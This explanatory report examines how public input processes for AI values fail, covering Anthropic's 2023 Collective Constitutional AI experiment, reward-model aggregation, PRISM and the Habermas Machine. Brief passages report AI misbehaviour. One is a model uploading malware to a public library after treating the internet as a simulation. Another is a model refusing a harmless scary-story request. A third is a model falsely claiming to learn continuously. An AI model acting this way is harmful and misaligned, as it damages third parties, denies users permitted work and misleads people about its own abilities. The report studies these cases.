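# How democratic processes for setting AI values fail: under-represented minorities, special-interest capture, uninformed participants and participation washing

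## What public input into AI behaviour is, and four ways it can fail

Public input into AI behaviour is the practice of asking people outside an AI company how its models should respond, including what to refuse, how to handle political disputes, and how frank to be about health or sex. Anthropic has asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a model, and Meta has run discussion forums. Other companies and governments have tried surveys, online votes and consultations. Any organised effort of this kind is a public input process, and its sponsor is the company or government that pays for it and decides what to do with the results. The input concerns the model's behaviour rules, some of which are written down, while others are only trained in through examples.

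Public input into AI behaviour can fail in four ways. The process can under-represent minorities, an organised interest can steer it, participants may know too little for their answers to mean much, and the sponsor can advertise the consultation without changing anything in response. Where these failures occur depends partly on how a behaviour rule gets into a model.

### How behaviour rules reach a model

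One route is human ratings. Workers compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The values behind these preferences stay implicit in the comparisons, along with the raters' biases, as Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living constitutions*.

Developers also shape AI behaviour with written principles. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In the original method, the model revises its draft answers against excerpts from the constitution and learns from the revised versions. An AI system then uses the same text to compare further answers, and its judgements replace the human ratings. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude now also uses the text to construct training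 conversations and rank possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, combines a small set of hard rules that users cannot override with a larger set of defaults that they can, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

Law mostly influences developers' rules for AI behaviour from outside. OpenAI's hard rules, for example, cover behaviour that would violate laws, so a statute can shape the written rules. Law does less to make developers consult anyone. The EU's AI Act requires stakeholder involvement, according to *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, a guest post on the AI policy site of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation). In an essay for the Technical University of Munich, Sharvari Bondre finds only limited duties to involve stakeholders, none of them explicit in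 the provisions on risk management and rights impact assessments. Bondre's account is safer to rely on because it names the provisions.

Written principles have the advantage that people can read and debate them, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts with the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But a constitution made of such principles is not necessarily democratic. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that ratings and constitutions are both techniques for putting values into a model, and that either experts or the public can choose those values in both cases.

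### Why ask the public

At present, employees of AI companies mostly choose the values their models are given. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not claim to have a constitution in the legal sense, meaning one that comes from the people it governs. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve changes.

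OpenAI gives two reasons for seeking public input. One is that even a more capable model cannot work out from "be helpful and safe" which trade-offs to make, because there is often no answer everyone can agree on. The other is legitimacy, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes as a key goal.

Critics outside the companies want more than that. Beltoft and colleagues, writing about national, open-source models in Denmark, fear that a country without its own AI constitution will inherit the norms of the big developers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments, though she is writing about the speed of development rather than how a given model behaves. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, see promise in participation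 but also a risk of co-optation, where participation ends up serving the organisers.

### The five steps

Every public input process goes through the same five steps, even if the sponsor does not notice that some of them involve a choice. For example, a company might want to know whether its assistant should discuss a user's medical symptoms or send the user to a doctor.

1. Choosing participants. The company might recruit a representative sample, a group whose make-up matches the population on stated characteristics such as age and gender. It might hold a lottery, or open a web page to anyone who turns up.
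2. Framing the questions. The company decides what is open for discussion and which answers are on offer. "Discuss or refer?" leaves out the possibility that the assistant first asks whether the user can get to a doctor.
3. Informing people. Participants may read a briefing, question experts and talk among themselves, or they may get nothing at all.
4. Aggregation. Some rule turns many views into one result: a majority vote, an average score, a requirement that opposing camps both approve.
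5. Uptake. The company decides, item by item, what to do with the result.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) similarly distinguishes between who participates at which stages, which design decisions are open to collective input, and how that input influences outcomes.

Public input that changes the wording of a model's constitution sets a new target for training, but somebody still has to check whether the model meets it. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house think tank, conceded at a Harvard event that Claude does not always follow its constitution. The Harvard Gazette describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation and uploaded malware to a public software library.

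### The four failures

Minorities are under-represented when a group that the rule affects is missing from the result or counts for too little in it. This can happen when participants are chosen. In the invented case, the sample includes nobody who lives hours from a clinic, and "see a doctor" wins easily. Bondre describes the common version, in which educated, tech-savvy people dominate because they are the easiest to reach. Even with a faultless sample, it can happen at aggregation. If one participant in twenty lives far from a clinic, a majority vote can override all of them. It can also happen at framing, when the option that the minority needs is not on the list.

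Special-interest capture occurs when an organised party with a stake in the result gains influence out of proportion to its numbers. For example, a firm that sells online medical consultations might have its staff fill in an AI company's open poll. The same firm could help to write the briefing or lobby the managers who decide how to use the results, so capture can happen at nearly every step. The sponsor also has a stake in the result, and it usually controls all five steps.

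Participants are uninformed when they answer without knowing the options or the consequences. For example, the panel might vote for direct medical answers without hearing how often the assistant misreads symptoms. This can happen because the informing step fails, but also because of how the question is framed. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) reports that in survey after survey paid for with American anti-poverty funds, poor housewives most wanted small playgrounds for their neighbourhoods. Most of the women didn't know what else they could ask for. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was a possibility. She gives no figures for this conjecture, but it is plausible that the women understood their own lives well and lacked only the list of options.

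Participation washing is claiming the legitimacy of public participation without giving participants influence over the decision. For example, a company might finish training its next model before its public survey closes, then announce that a thousand people helped write the model's rules. The failure happens at the uptake step, but a sponsor can set it up at the framing step by asking the public only harmless questions.

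Guarding against one failure can cause another. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a process in which 1,000 citizens propose provisions for a constitution and may claim that an existing provision is contested. A committee of 50, half developers and half citizens picked by lot, votes on the proposals and claims. Some of the citizens are bad actors. When they push harmful provisions, no more than a tenth of the adopted text is harmful in at least 95 percent of runs, until they exceed 55 percent of the citizens. When they instead flood the committee with bogus claims of disagreement, that threshold is 80 percent, but the bogus claims crowd out genuine ones. Averaged over all proportions of bad actors, the committee upheld 46 percent of genuine claims under flooding, compared with 83 percent under the other attack.

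The developers' share of the seats protects the text. When at least three quarters of the citizens were bad actors using a mixture of both attacks, a committee with 75 percent developers still kept out practically all the harmful text, while the text accepted by a committee with 25 percent developers was typically almost all harmful. However, the simulation assumes that every developer is honest, and all its numbers rest on assumed probabilities, so they should not be read as forecasts about real publics. The trade-off still seems real. A sponsor can keep outsiders from capturing a process by keeping control of the decision, but this reduces citizens' power and doesn't help if the sponsor is the interested party. Beltoft and colleagues offer no mechanism against participation washing, which they call hard to prevent by design, but they urge developers to take the contributions seriously.

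### Arnstein's ladder and the term "participation washing"

The usual scale for measuring participants' influence comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, arranged what she had seen there as a ladder of eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation, in which officials hold meetings to educate or "cure" the people who come. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism. People receive information or give their views, and under placation a few sit on boards, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three are degrees of citizen power. In partnership, citizens negotiate and share decisions with officials; under delegated power, they have the dominant say over a particular plan; under citizen control, they run the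 programme.

New Haven, Connecticut, appears on more than one rung of Arnstein's ladder. At a public meeting on the city's Model Cities application, officials asked for a show of hands on whether residents favoured a health clinic, which an observer likened to asking who favours motherhood. Residents responded by demanding control, and ended up with a neighbourhood corporation that held 11 of the 21 seats on the programme's board and $110,000 of the $117,000 planning grant. Arnstein counted about 15 of the programme's first 75 cities where residents had gained a significant share of power. In all but one of them, the city shared power because angry residents demanded it, not on its own initiative.

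Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies. Neither the powerless nor the powerful are a single bloc, a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs, and hers leaves out obstacles to participation such as racism among officials and weak organisation among the poor. The ladder also measures only influence, so a process could sit on a high rung and still miss minorities. There is a hint of this in Arnstein's own material, where the residents who took part in Model Cities were more typical of the upwardly mobile working class than of the unemployed or the young.

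Most AI projects sit low on the ladder of participation. The OECD guest post cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which consulted communities on narrow details of implementation. Beltoft and colleagues rate the citizens' input in their own scheme as largely tokenism, and ask only that designers say which rung their project is on and why. That seems the right demand, because consultation doesn't mislead anyone when it is described as consultation.

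Consultation presented as something more is called "participation-washing". Corsi, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *From inclusion to illusion*, credit the term to *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020). Sloane and colleagues warned against participation-washing but did not claim to have invented the word, and they described an impulse already familiar from international development and urban design. They also used the term more broadly than is now common. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and counted as work the unpaid labour of people who label data for machine learning when they solve picture puzzles to prove they are human. They were worried in part about such labour being presented as inclusion. The OECD post uses a narrower meaning that suits public input processes, a claim of inclusion without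 any redistribution of power.

### What a process has to achieve

Whether a flaw amounts to a failure depends on what the process is for. Steingrüber and Baum describe two kinds of justification for public input. The instrumental kind is that asking the public leads to better rules, and the non-instrumental kind is that people are entitled to a say whatever the results. The alternative in both cases is what they call an epistocratic approach, which leaves the rules to ethics experts or their theories.

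The instrumental case rests partly on the idea that people know best what is good for them, and partly on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each voter independently has a 55 percent chance of picking the right answer. A majority vote among 101 people is right about 84 percent of the time, and one among 1,001 people is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If each voter's chance is 45 percent, the larger group is almost certainly wrong. On this justification, uninformed participants nearly defeat the purpose of the process, and an organised campaign also weakens it because its members do not vote independently. Leaving out a minority matters to the extent that its members know something the others don't. If the result is bad, ignoring it can even be the right choice.

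Sceptics can reasonably reply that experts could vote among themselves and get the same statistical benefit, and that each expert may be more likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which fits poorly with the uncertainty about values that led people to propose public input. They accept that experts may have biases that disadvantage certain groups, but a defender of public input has to show how large that risk is and that the public process does not share it.

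The non-instrumental view reverses much of this ranking. An excluded minority is wronged even if its votes would have changed nothing, and participation washing denies people the say they were owed. Participants' ignorance matters less, since elections do not test voters' knowledge either, though someone the sponsor misled about the options has hardly had a say. Special-interest capture remains serious because it gives some people more say than others.

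The usual argument for this view is that developers otherwise impose their values on users. Steingrüber and Baum read "impose" as coercion and find the argument incomplete. If an assistant refuses to buy meat for its user and has become the standard way to shop, whoever wrote its rules may be coercing the user. There is no coercion if another assistant will place the order or the user can go to the shop. Experts could therefore answer the objection without any public process, by making sure that people can always choose among AIs with different values. They could also use a decision rule made for moral uncertainty, which scores every option under each moral theory, weights the scores by each theory's credibility, and picks the option with the highest total. The strength of the demand for a say would then depend a good deal on how concentrated the market is and how similar the leading models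 are.

Somebody also has to choose the voting rule and the participants before the public can approve anything, and those choices need their own justification, which leads to a regress. Whatever everyone affected can agree on may also be too little to regulate a model. Steingrüber and Baum don't treat any of these points as decisive. They conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and for at least some uses they favour a mix of expert judgement and targeted public input, with safeguards against AI monopolies. They leave open which questions should go to whom. A company taking this approach might have specialists set its rules on bioweapons and ask the public how the model should talk about politics, as long as it tells people beforehand which of the two they are being asked about.

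## Anthropic's 2023 experiment: a constitution drafted by 1,000 Americans

Collective Constitutional AI was an experiment in which Anthropic trained a language model on principles that members of the American public had written and voted on. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI. Anthropic employees had put together the constitution Claude used at the time. Anthropic conceded in *Collective Constitutional AI*, the blog post that announced the results, that this gave developers an outsized role in selecting a model's values.

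The team published its data and listed its judgement calls, so readers can trace the public's input through each step and see where people, and later their views, dropped out.

### Who took part

The team chose to recruit a representative sample after considering social media ads, its own contacts, and affinity groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The team did not match on race because it depended on PureSpectrum's demographic tracking tools, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the academic paper on the experiment.

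Candidates also had to pass a screen of two multiple-choice questions, one about what they had discussed with friends or family in the last month and one about what news they had read in the last four months. The team invited only people who selected generative AI or ChatGPT both times. It added the screen because participants in its pilots had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. One pilot entry trailed off into "I don't know if you're going on vacation but you know I". The team had tried various ways of educating people about the topic, but the problem remained.

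Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans already knew of ChatGPT in March 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023). In the same survey, only 18 percent of adults had heard a lot about ChatGPT, which makes the assumption look doubtful. Those who had heard a little may well have failed a screen that required both a recent conversation and a recent article, even if awareness grew in the following months.

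Awareness also differed between groups. About eight in ten adults with a postgraduate degree had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 41 percent of those with a high school education or less. So had 78 percent of Asian adults, about six in ten White adults and roughly half of Black and Hispanic adults. Men were more likely to have heard of it than women, as were adults under 30 compared with older adults.

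Matching the sample on income, age and gender can correct the totals for those groups, but it still leaves out the people within each group who don't follow AI news. A low-income participant who passes the screen is probably not a typical low-income American. The team didn't match on education or race, so those gaps may have carried over into the sample.

The screen exposes a trade-off between informed and representative participants. The team got statements it couldn't use without the screen, but using it excluded the people who knew least about AI, even though a chatbot at a bank or a benefits office may affect them as much as anyone. The screen also didn't ensure that participants knew much. In March 2023 only 14 percent of adults had tried ChatGPT, so a person could qualify by reading one article and mentioning it in conversation.

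The obvious alternative is to admit uninformed people and then inform them. For communities with little exposure to AI, Huang and colleagues recommend a more extensive educational component and more time for deliberation. They add that they could have shown their own participants examples of how a model behaves. Educating participants costs more and gives whoever writes the material some influence over the answers, but it doesn't exclude anyone for being uninformed. Huang and colleagues present their method as one approach towards a fair process because every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote, but that equality applied only to people who had passed the screening.

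### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements from other participants and can add their own. Anthropic called the exercise an online deliberation process, but participants could not discuss the statements with each other.

The team loaded 21 seed statements as examples, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The published average of 34 appears to be a slip, since it matches the average number of votes per statement.

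CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand, and kept 275, less than a quarter of the total. Many of the others were duplicates, unintelligible or hateful. But the criteria also excluded statements that were irrelevant, technically infeasible, or about the product's capabilities rather than its values, and applying these required judgement. For example, CIP removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Whether an assistant should report crimes is still a question about values, even if the 2023 model couldn't do it. CIP also removed a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI. Anthropic acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with these decisions.

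So the organisers made the largest cut, before any voting rule applied. There is no evidence that CIP made it to favour Anthropic, and outsiders can check because the raw statements are published.

### How group-aware consensus works

The team then had to choose among the 275 statements. It used group-aware consensus, a score that Polis calculates in two stages.

Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups. It uses principal components analysis to place them on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and then uses k-means clustering to divide the map into groups. It found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to more than 1,002 because the figures come from the raw data, before the team removed invalid participants.

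Polis then estimates, for each group, the probability that a random member agrees with the statement, and multiplies these probabilities. For a statement *s* and groups A and B:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

The score runs from 0, when at least one group has no members who agree, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees. Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. Overall agreement is 79 percent, which would win any ordinary vote. The score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, because half of the smaller group does not agree.

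Anthropic set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in its existing constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95 ideas. The team wanted the two texts to be comparable, and it worried that its training method might fail on a constitution of very different length. The last statement included scored 0.723, so a statement needed about 85 percent approval in each group (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225), or unanimity in one group and 72.3 percent in the other. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements passed. More of the public's ideas would have been included if Anthropic's employees had written a longer constitution.

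### What the score does to a small minority

Huang and colleagues chose this score partly to protect against a "tyranny of the majority". It protects a large opinion group that Polis has detected, but gives almost no protection to a small minority inside one of those groups.

In a hypothetical process, 1,000 participants are split into two groups of 500, and one group includes 50 people who live far from a clinic. One statement says the assistant should give fuller medical answers to anyone who can't reach a doctor. All 50 support it, as do 60 percent of everyone else. Approval is therefore 64 percent in their group (50 + 270 = 320 people) and 60 percent in the other. The score is 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.38, so the statement is excluded, even though a majority in both groups and all the people it concerns support it.

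With unanimous support from the 50, the statement would need approval from about 84 percent of everyone else to reach 0.723. If the 50 were no more likely than others to approve it, the figure would be 85 percent.

The minority can't stop a statement it dislikes either. Suppose 90 percent of everyone else approves of the rule "always tell users to see a doctor" and all 50 members of the minority reject it. Approval in the minority's group is then 405 out of 500, or 81 percent, and the score is 0.81 × 0.90 = 0.729, which is high enough for the rule to enter the constitution.

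Recognising the 50 as a separate group in Polis would only partly help. Their zero approval of the rule they reject would be multiplied into its score, blocking it. But their own proposal would score 1.00 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, slightly worse than before. Recognition gives a group a veto over other people's statements but no extra power to pass its own. That veto would also appeal to anyone who can create a bloc of fake participants. And a minority whose members disagree with their neighbours on only one or two matters is unlikely to form a cluster at all.

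*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This understates the threshold, since a bare majority falls far short of 0.723, but it is about right for a minority of this size. Training on preference ratings can lose minority views in a similar way.

The sample was also too small to show much about small groups. If every vote had gone to one of the 275 remaining statements, each would have received about 139 votes on average, about seven of them from a group making up 5 percent of participants.

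Huang and colleagues did not break the results down by demographic group. They give privacy as one reason, and they also didn't want to claim that their data "spoke for" particular groups. Those are respectable reasons, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a breakdown could help ensure that marginalised voices are adequately represented. Without one, readers can't tell whether older or poorer participants approved of the final principles as much as everyone else did.

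### What the public constitution contained

After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions to the model, the team had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution. The two shared about half of their concepts. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

The process worked well for one minority, people with disabilities. The public constitution included a principle that the model should prefer the response most understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities, while the constitution written by Anthropic's employees had no principle specifically about disability. A consensus score works for a minority when most other people already sympathise with that minority.

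Groups that attract less public sympathy fared worse. The seed statements, which were on the platform from the start, included prioritising the needs of marginalised communities, rectifying historical injustices and respecting non-Western perspectives. None of these has a clear counterpart among the 75 principles, presumably because they scored too low. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), which sets the two texts side by side, shows that the company's own constitution devoted four of its 58 principles to avoiding offence or harm to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. People outside the United States had no vote in the experiment, and the public constitution lacked a protection that Anthropic employees had written for many of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the text is unlikely to reflect other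 publics.

The score also filtered out disagreement. The seed statements that failed to win over both groups included two opposing ones: that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The principles that survived include some that are hard to object to or learn much from, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable".

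Huang and colleagues read the voting more optimistically. They measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median statement scored 0.25, which they take as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. But they acknowledge that people may agree on a high-level principle and disagree about how to implement it. The team also did not ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict. It left those trade-offs to the model, although developers say they most need the public's help with trade-offs.

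The team also treated every principle as equally important. Merging duplicates stopped popular ideas from gaining weight because participants had submitted them several times. Anthropic was not sure that merging them was right, since keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better.

### What the trained models showed

The team trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small Claude model of the time. The public model used the public constitution and the standard model used Anthropic's. Everything else was identical, including the data, the prompts and the number of training steps, so any systematic difference should come from the constitutions.

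| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness to human raters (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| Match to US political opinions (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

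The two models were practically the same in capabilities and helpfulness. The reports on harmlessness are inconsistent. Huang and colleagues give the standard model a lead of 22 Elo points, which they call only just statistically significant, but the row in their table is labelled "harmfulness". Anthropic's blog post reported no significant difference. A lead of that size means winning about 53 percent of comparisons, so the discrepancy matters little.

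The public model's best result was on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. (An invented example is asking which of two people, one old and one young, had trouble with a phone.) The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions, with especially large improvements on disability and physical appearance. The improvement on disability fits the wording of the public constitution. Anthropic described the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

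On political questions, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were less like the public's. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Their explanation is plausible, and it would mean the result isn't a failure, since participants had asked for a neutral assistant rather than one that shared their politics.

None of these tests measured whether the public model followed the public constitution. The evidence for that is a set of example answers to prompts the team had written to bring out differences. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on AI constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. The team also used the same database of training prompts for both models. Anthropic called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant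 to those prompts.

The comparison also doesn't show that public input caused the lower bias, only that a different text produced a different model. A few employees might have achieved the same result if they had thought to add a principle on disability. To separate the effect of the process from that of the wording, the team would have needed a third constitution, perhaps one that experts wrote to the same length and in the same tone.

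Some example answers suggest what participants would have wanted to know before they voted. One of their principles was to choose the "least scary" response. When the team asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the standard model wrote one. Another principle favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously, while the standard model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training. Few voters would have foreseen either effect from a one-line statement. Showing them sample answers might have changed some votes, and it would have helped people who passed the screen as much as those who failed it.

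Decisions that no participant saw also shaped the models. Early versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness, and found that the weighting mattered far more than it had expected. Anthropic said the team might not have been able to train the models without working closely with the method's inventors. An independent body trying to turn public principles into a model would have faced the same difficulty and had less access to those inventors.

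### What Anthropic did with the results

The voting page told participants that the team would use the rules to "directly instruct" its chatbot, that the AI would be widely used, and that voters would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". The team trained a chatbot on the rules, but as a research model for comparison. Claude continued to use the constitution that employees had compiled. The blog post set no timetable for adopting the public's principles in Claude and did not promise participants a reply on individual items.

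For the Claude 3 models, released in 2024 and still trained with its constitutional method, Anthropic added a principle to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights, and credited the experiment as its source. This was a real change to a commercial product, and it came from the part of the public constitution with the best evidence behind it, but it was only one principle out of 75. CIP, which called the experiment a success, had hoped that developers would build such processes into their foundation models, the large general models behind commercial products.

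It would be harsh to call this participation washing. Anthropic described the work as an experiment and the findings as very preliminary, and the paper does not claim that the participants represent the will of the American public. But the team overstated to participants what it would do with their rules. It could accurately have told them, "We will train a research model on your rules and may adopt some of them," and few people would probably have refused to take part on those terms.

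Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) that, in January 2026, Anthropic was moving away from training Claude on a simple list of principles and towards a document meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. This change removes some of the technical reasons for condensing the public's views into 95 ideas and a fixed sentence pattern. A public input process today could ask participants for their reasons, or for their judgements on difficult cases.

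Anthropic probably didn't hold a public survey or vote for the new document, though this is an inference. Askell and her co-authors credit colleagues, external reviewers and several Claude models. Neither the credits nor ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions a survey or vote of the public.

It is also unclear whether the public will have a say in future changes. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi points out that the text doesn't settle who is in charge of amendments or who must approve them. He suggests that, at a minimum, Anthropic should always consult Amanda Askell, an employee and one of the document's lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model, and say publicly if it overrides either. This safeguard would not include consulting the public. In its announcement of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic still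 listed as an open question how society will help companies determine the right values for AI systems.

Anthropic has since consulted outsiders in a different way. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes several months of dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and says Anthropic wants to include a broader range of people later. According to a machine-generated Russian summary, the talks are meant to inform Claude's constitution, the values Anthropic trains into the model and the behaviours it tests. The summary also describes an experiment, prompted by a discussion of mentors as an external conscience, in which Claude received a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments at key moments.

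The 2023 screen exposed a trade-off between informed and representative participants, and these dialogues are closer to the informed end. The guests know their subject and have time to explain themselves, and some may speak for traditions that an American sample would barely include. But they were invited for their learning or position, and a scholar or member of the clergy may not share the views of ordinary believers. They also don't vote, so there is no result that Anthropic could be seen to ignore, which makes the dialogues closer to expert advice than to a public input process.

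## How combining opinions loses minorities: the PRISM dataset and the Habermas Machine

Sponsors usually have to combine the opinions they collect, and the views of a minority they took care to recruit can be lost in the process. This can happen when a developer trains a model on thousands of ratings or when a language model condenses a group's opinions into one text.

### Reward learning as a voting rule

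Training on human ratings usually relies on a reward model, a separate AI model that gives each answer a single score. The developer fits it so that the scores predict which of two answers raters pick. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

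Suppose a user describes a worrying symptom. Answer A briefly tells the user to see a doctor, and answer B adds a long explanation of what to do in the meantime. Of 100 raters, 90 slightly prefer A because it is short, and each would gain 1 point of welfare from it. The other ten live hours from a clinic, and A would hurt them badly, so each would lose 20 points. A wins the vote 90 to 10, but average welfare falls by 1.1 points ((90 − 200) / 100 = −1.1).

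The best-fitting difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 90/10, or about 2.2. It would be the same whether A made the ten raters worse off by 0.2 each or by 2,000 each, because they only reported which answer they preferred.

A good compromise doesn't necessarily help. Answer C gives the same advice as B in two sentences, and everyone likes it better than B:

| Answer | Welfare of each of the 90 | Welfare of each of the 10 | Average welfare | Wins out of 200 comparisons |
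|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: see a doctor | +1 | −20 | −1.1 | 180 |
| B: long explanation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C: short explanation | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.86 | 110 |

If raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by total wins. This matches the ranking from the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Answer A wins easily, even though C is almost as good for the majority and spares the minority.

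The next stage of training can make the result more lopsided than the vote. The developer trains the model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give A and B at first, the odds of A over B in the ideal solution are e^(2.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as the raters' votes. With β at 0.1, they are about 3.5 billion to 1, so the minority's preferred answer practically never appears.

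Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, and a real reward model also takes the prompt into account. It may learn that B or C is better for someone who mentions living far from a clinic, but that doesn't help users who don't think to mention it.

A developer may not be able to find the problem afterwards either, because the votes alone don't show whether ten dissenting votes came from people with a serious shared reason or from careless clicks. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, criticised existing collections of human feedback for relying too heavily on choices between two options and recording little about the raters.

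### PRISM: changing who rates the models

Kirk and colleagues' own dataset, PRISM, links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Participants filled in a survey, then held up to six conversations with language models from a set of 21. The team asked them to raise something related to their values in two conversations and something controversial in another two, and let them talk about anything in the other two. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

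PRISM includes UK and US samples matched to census data on age, ethnicity and gender. The dataset as a whole still skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

The team combined the ratings into a ranking based on how often each model beat the others. With random samples of 100 people, collective preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so chance could easily decide which came first. The ranking also depended on where participants lived. Relative to the overall ranking, mistral-7b was seven places higher among participants in Africa, llama-7b was seven places lower in Asia, and palm-2 was four places lower in the US. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite.

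A shift in rank matters most if it changes which model a sponsor picks. Kirk and colleagues therefore simulated panels that each chose the model with the highest average rating, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. In the US data, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by panels of 100 representative participants.

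Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to choose models that suited the overall population better than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white people were worse off. One possible explanation is that white people, as the majority, largely determine the average, so an all-white panel measures the majority's preferences more precisely. A sponsor that checked only average satisfaction would conclude that excluding non-white people had improved the process.

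Even a perfectly representative panel would have to impose one model on people who disagree about which is best. The most popular model in the US sample was a participant's top choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

PRISM measures how much participants liked the answers, rather than harm. Participants judged answers of about 50 words or fewer and didn't have to live with the consequences, so nothing in the data corresponds to the loss of 20 in the invented example. PRISM is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the result and that an average can hide a minority's losses, but not that those losses are large.

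### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also combine opinions by drafting a text that everyone in a group might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested such a system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. In their experiments, 5,734 people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants did not discuss how an AI should behave, but a developer could put behaviour rules to people in the same way.

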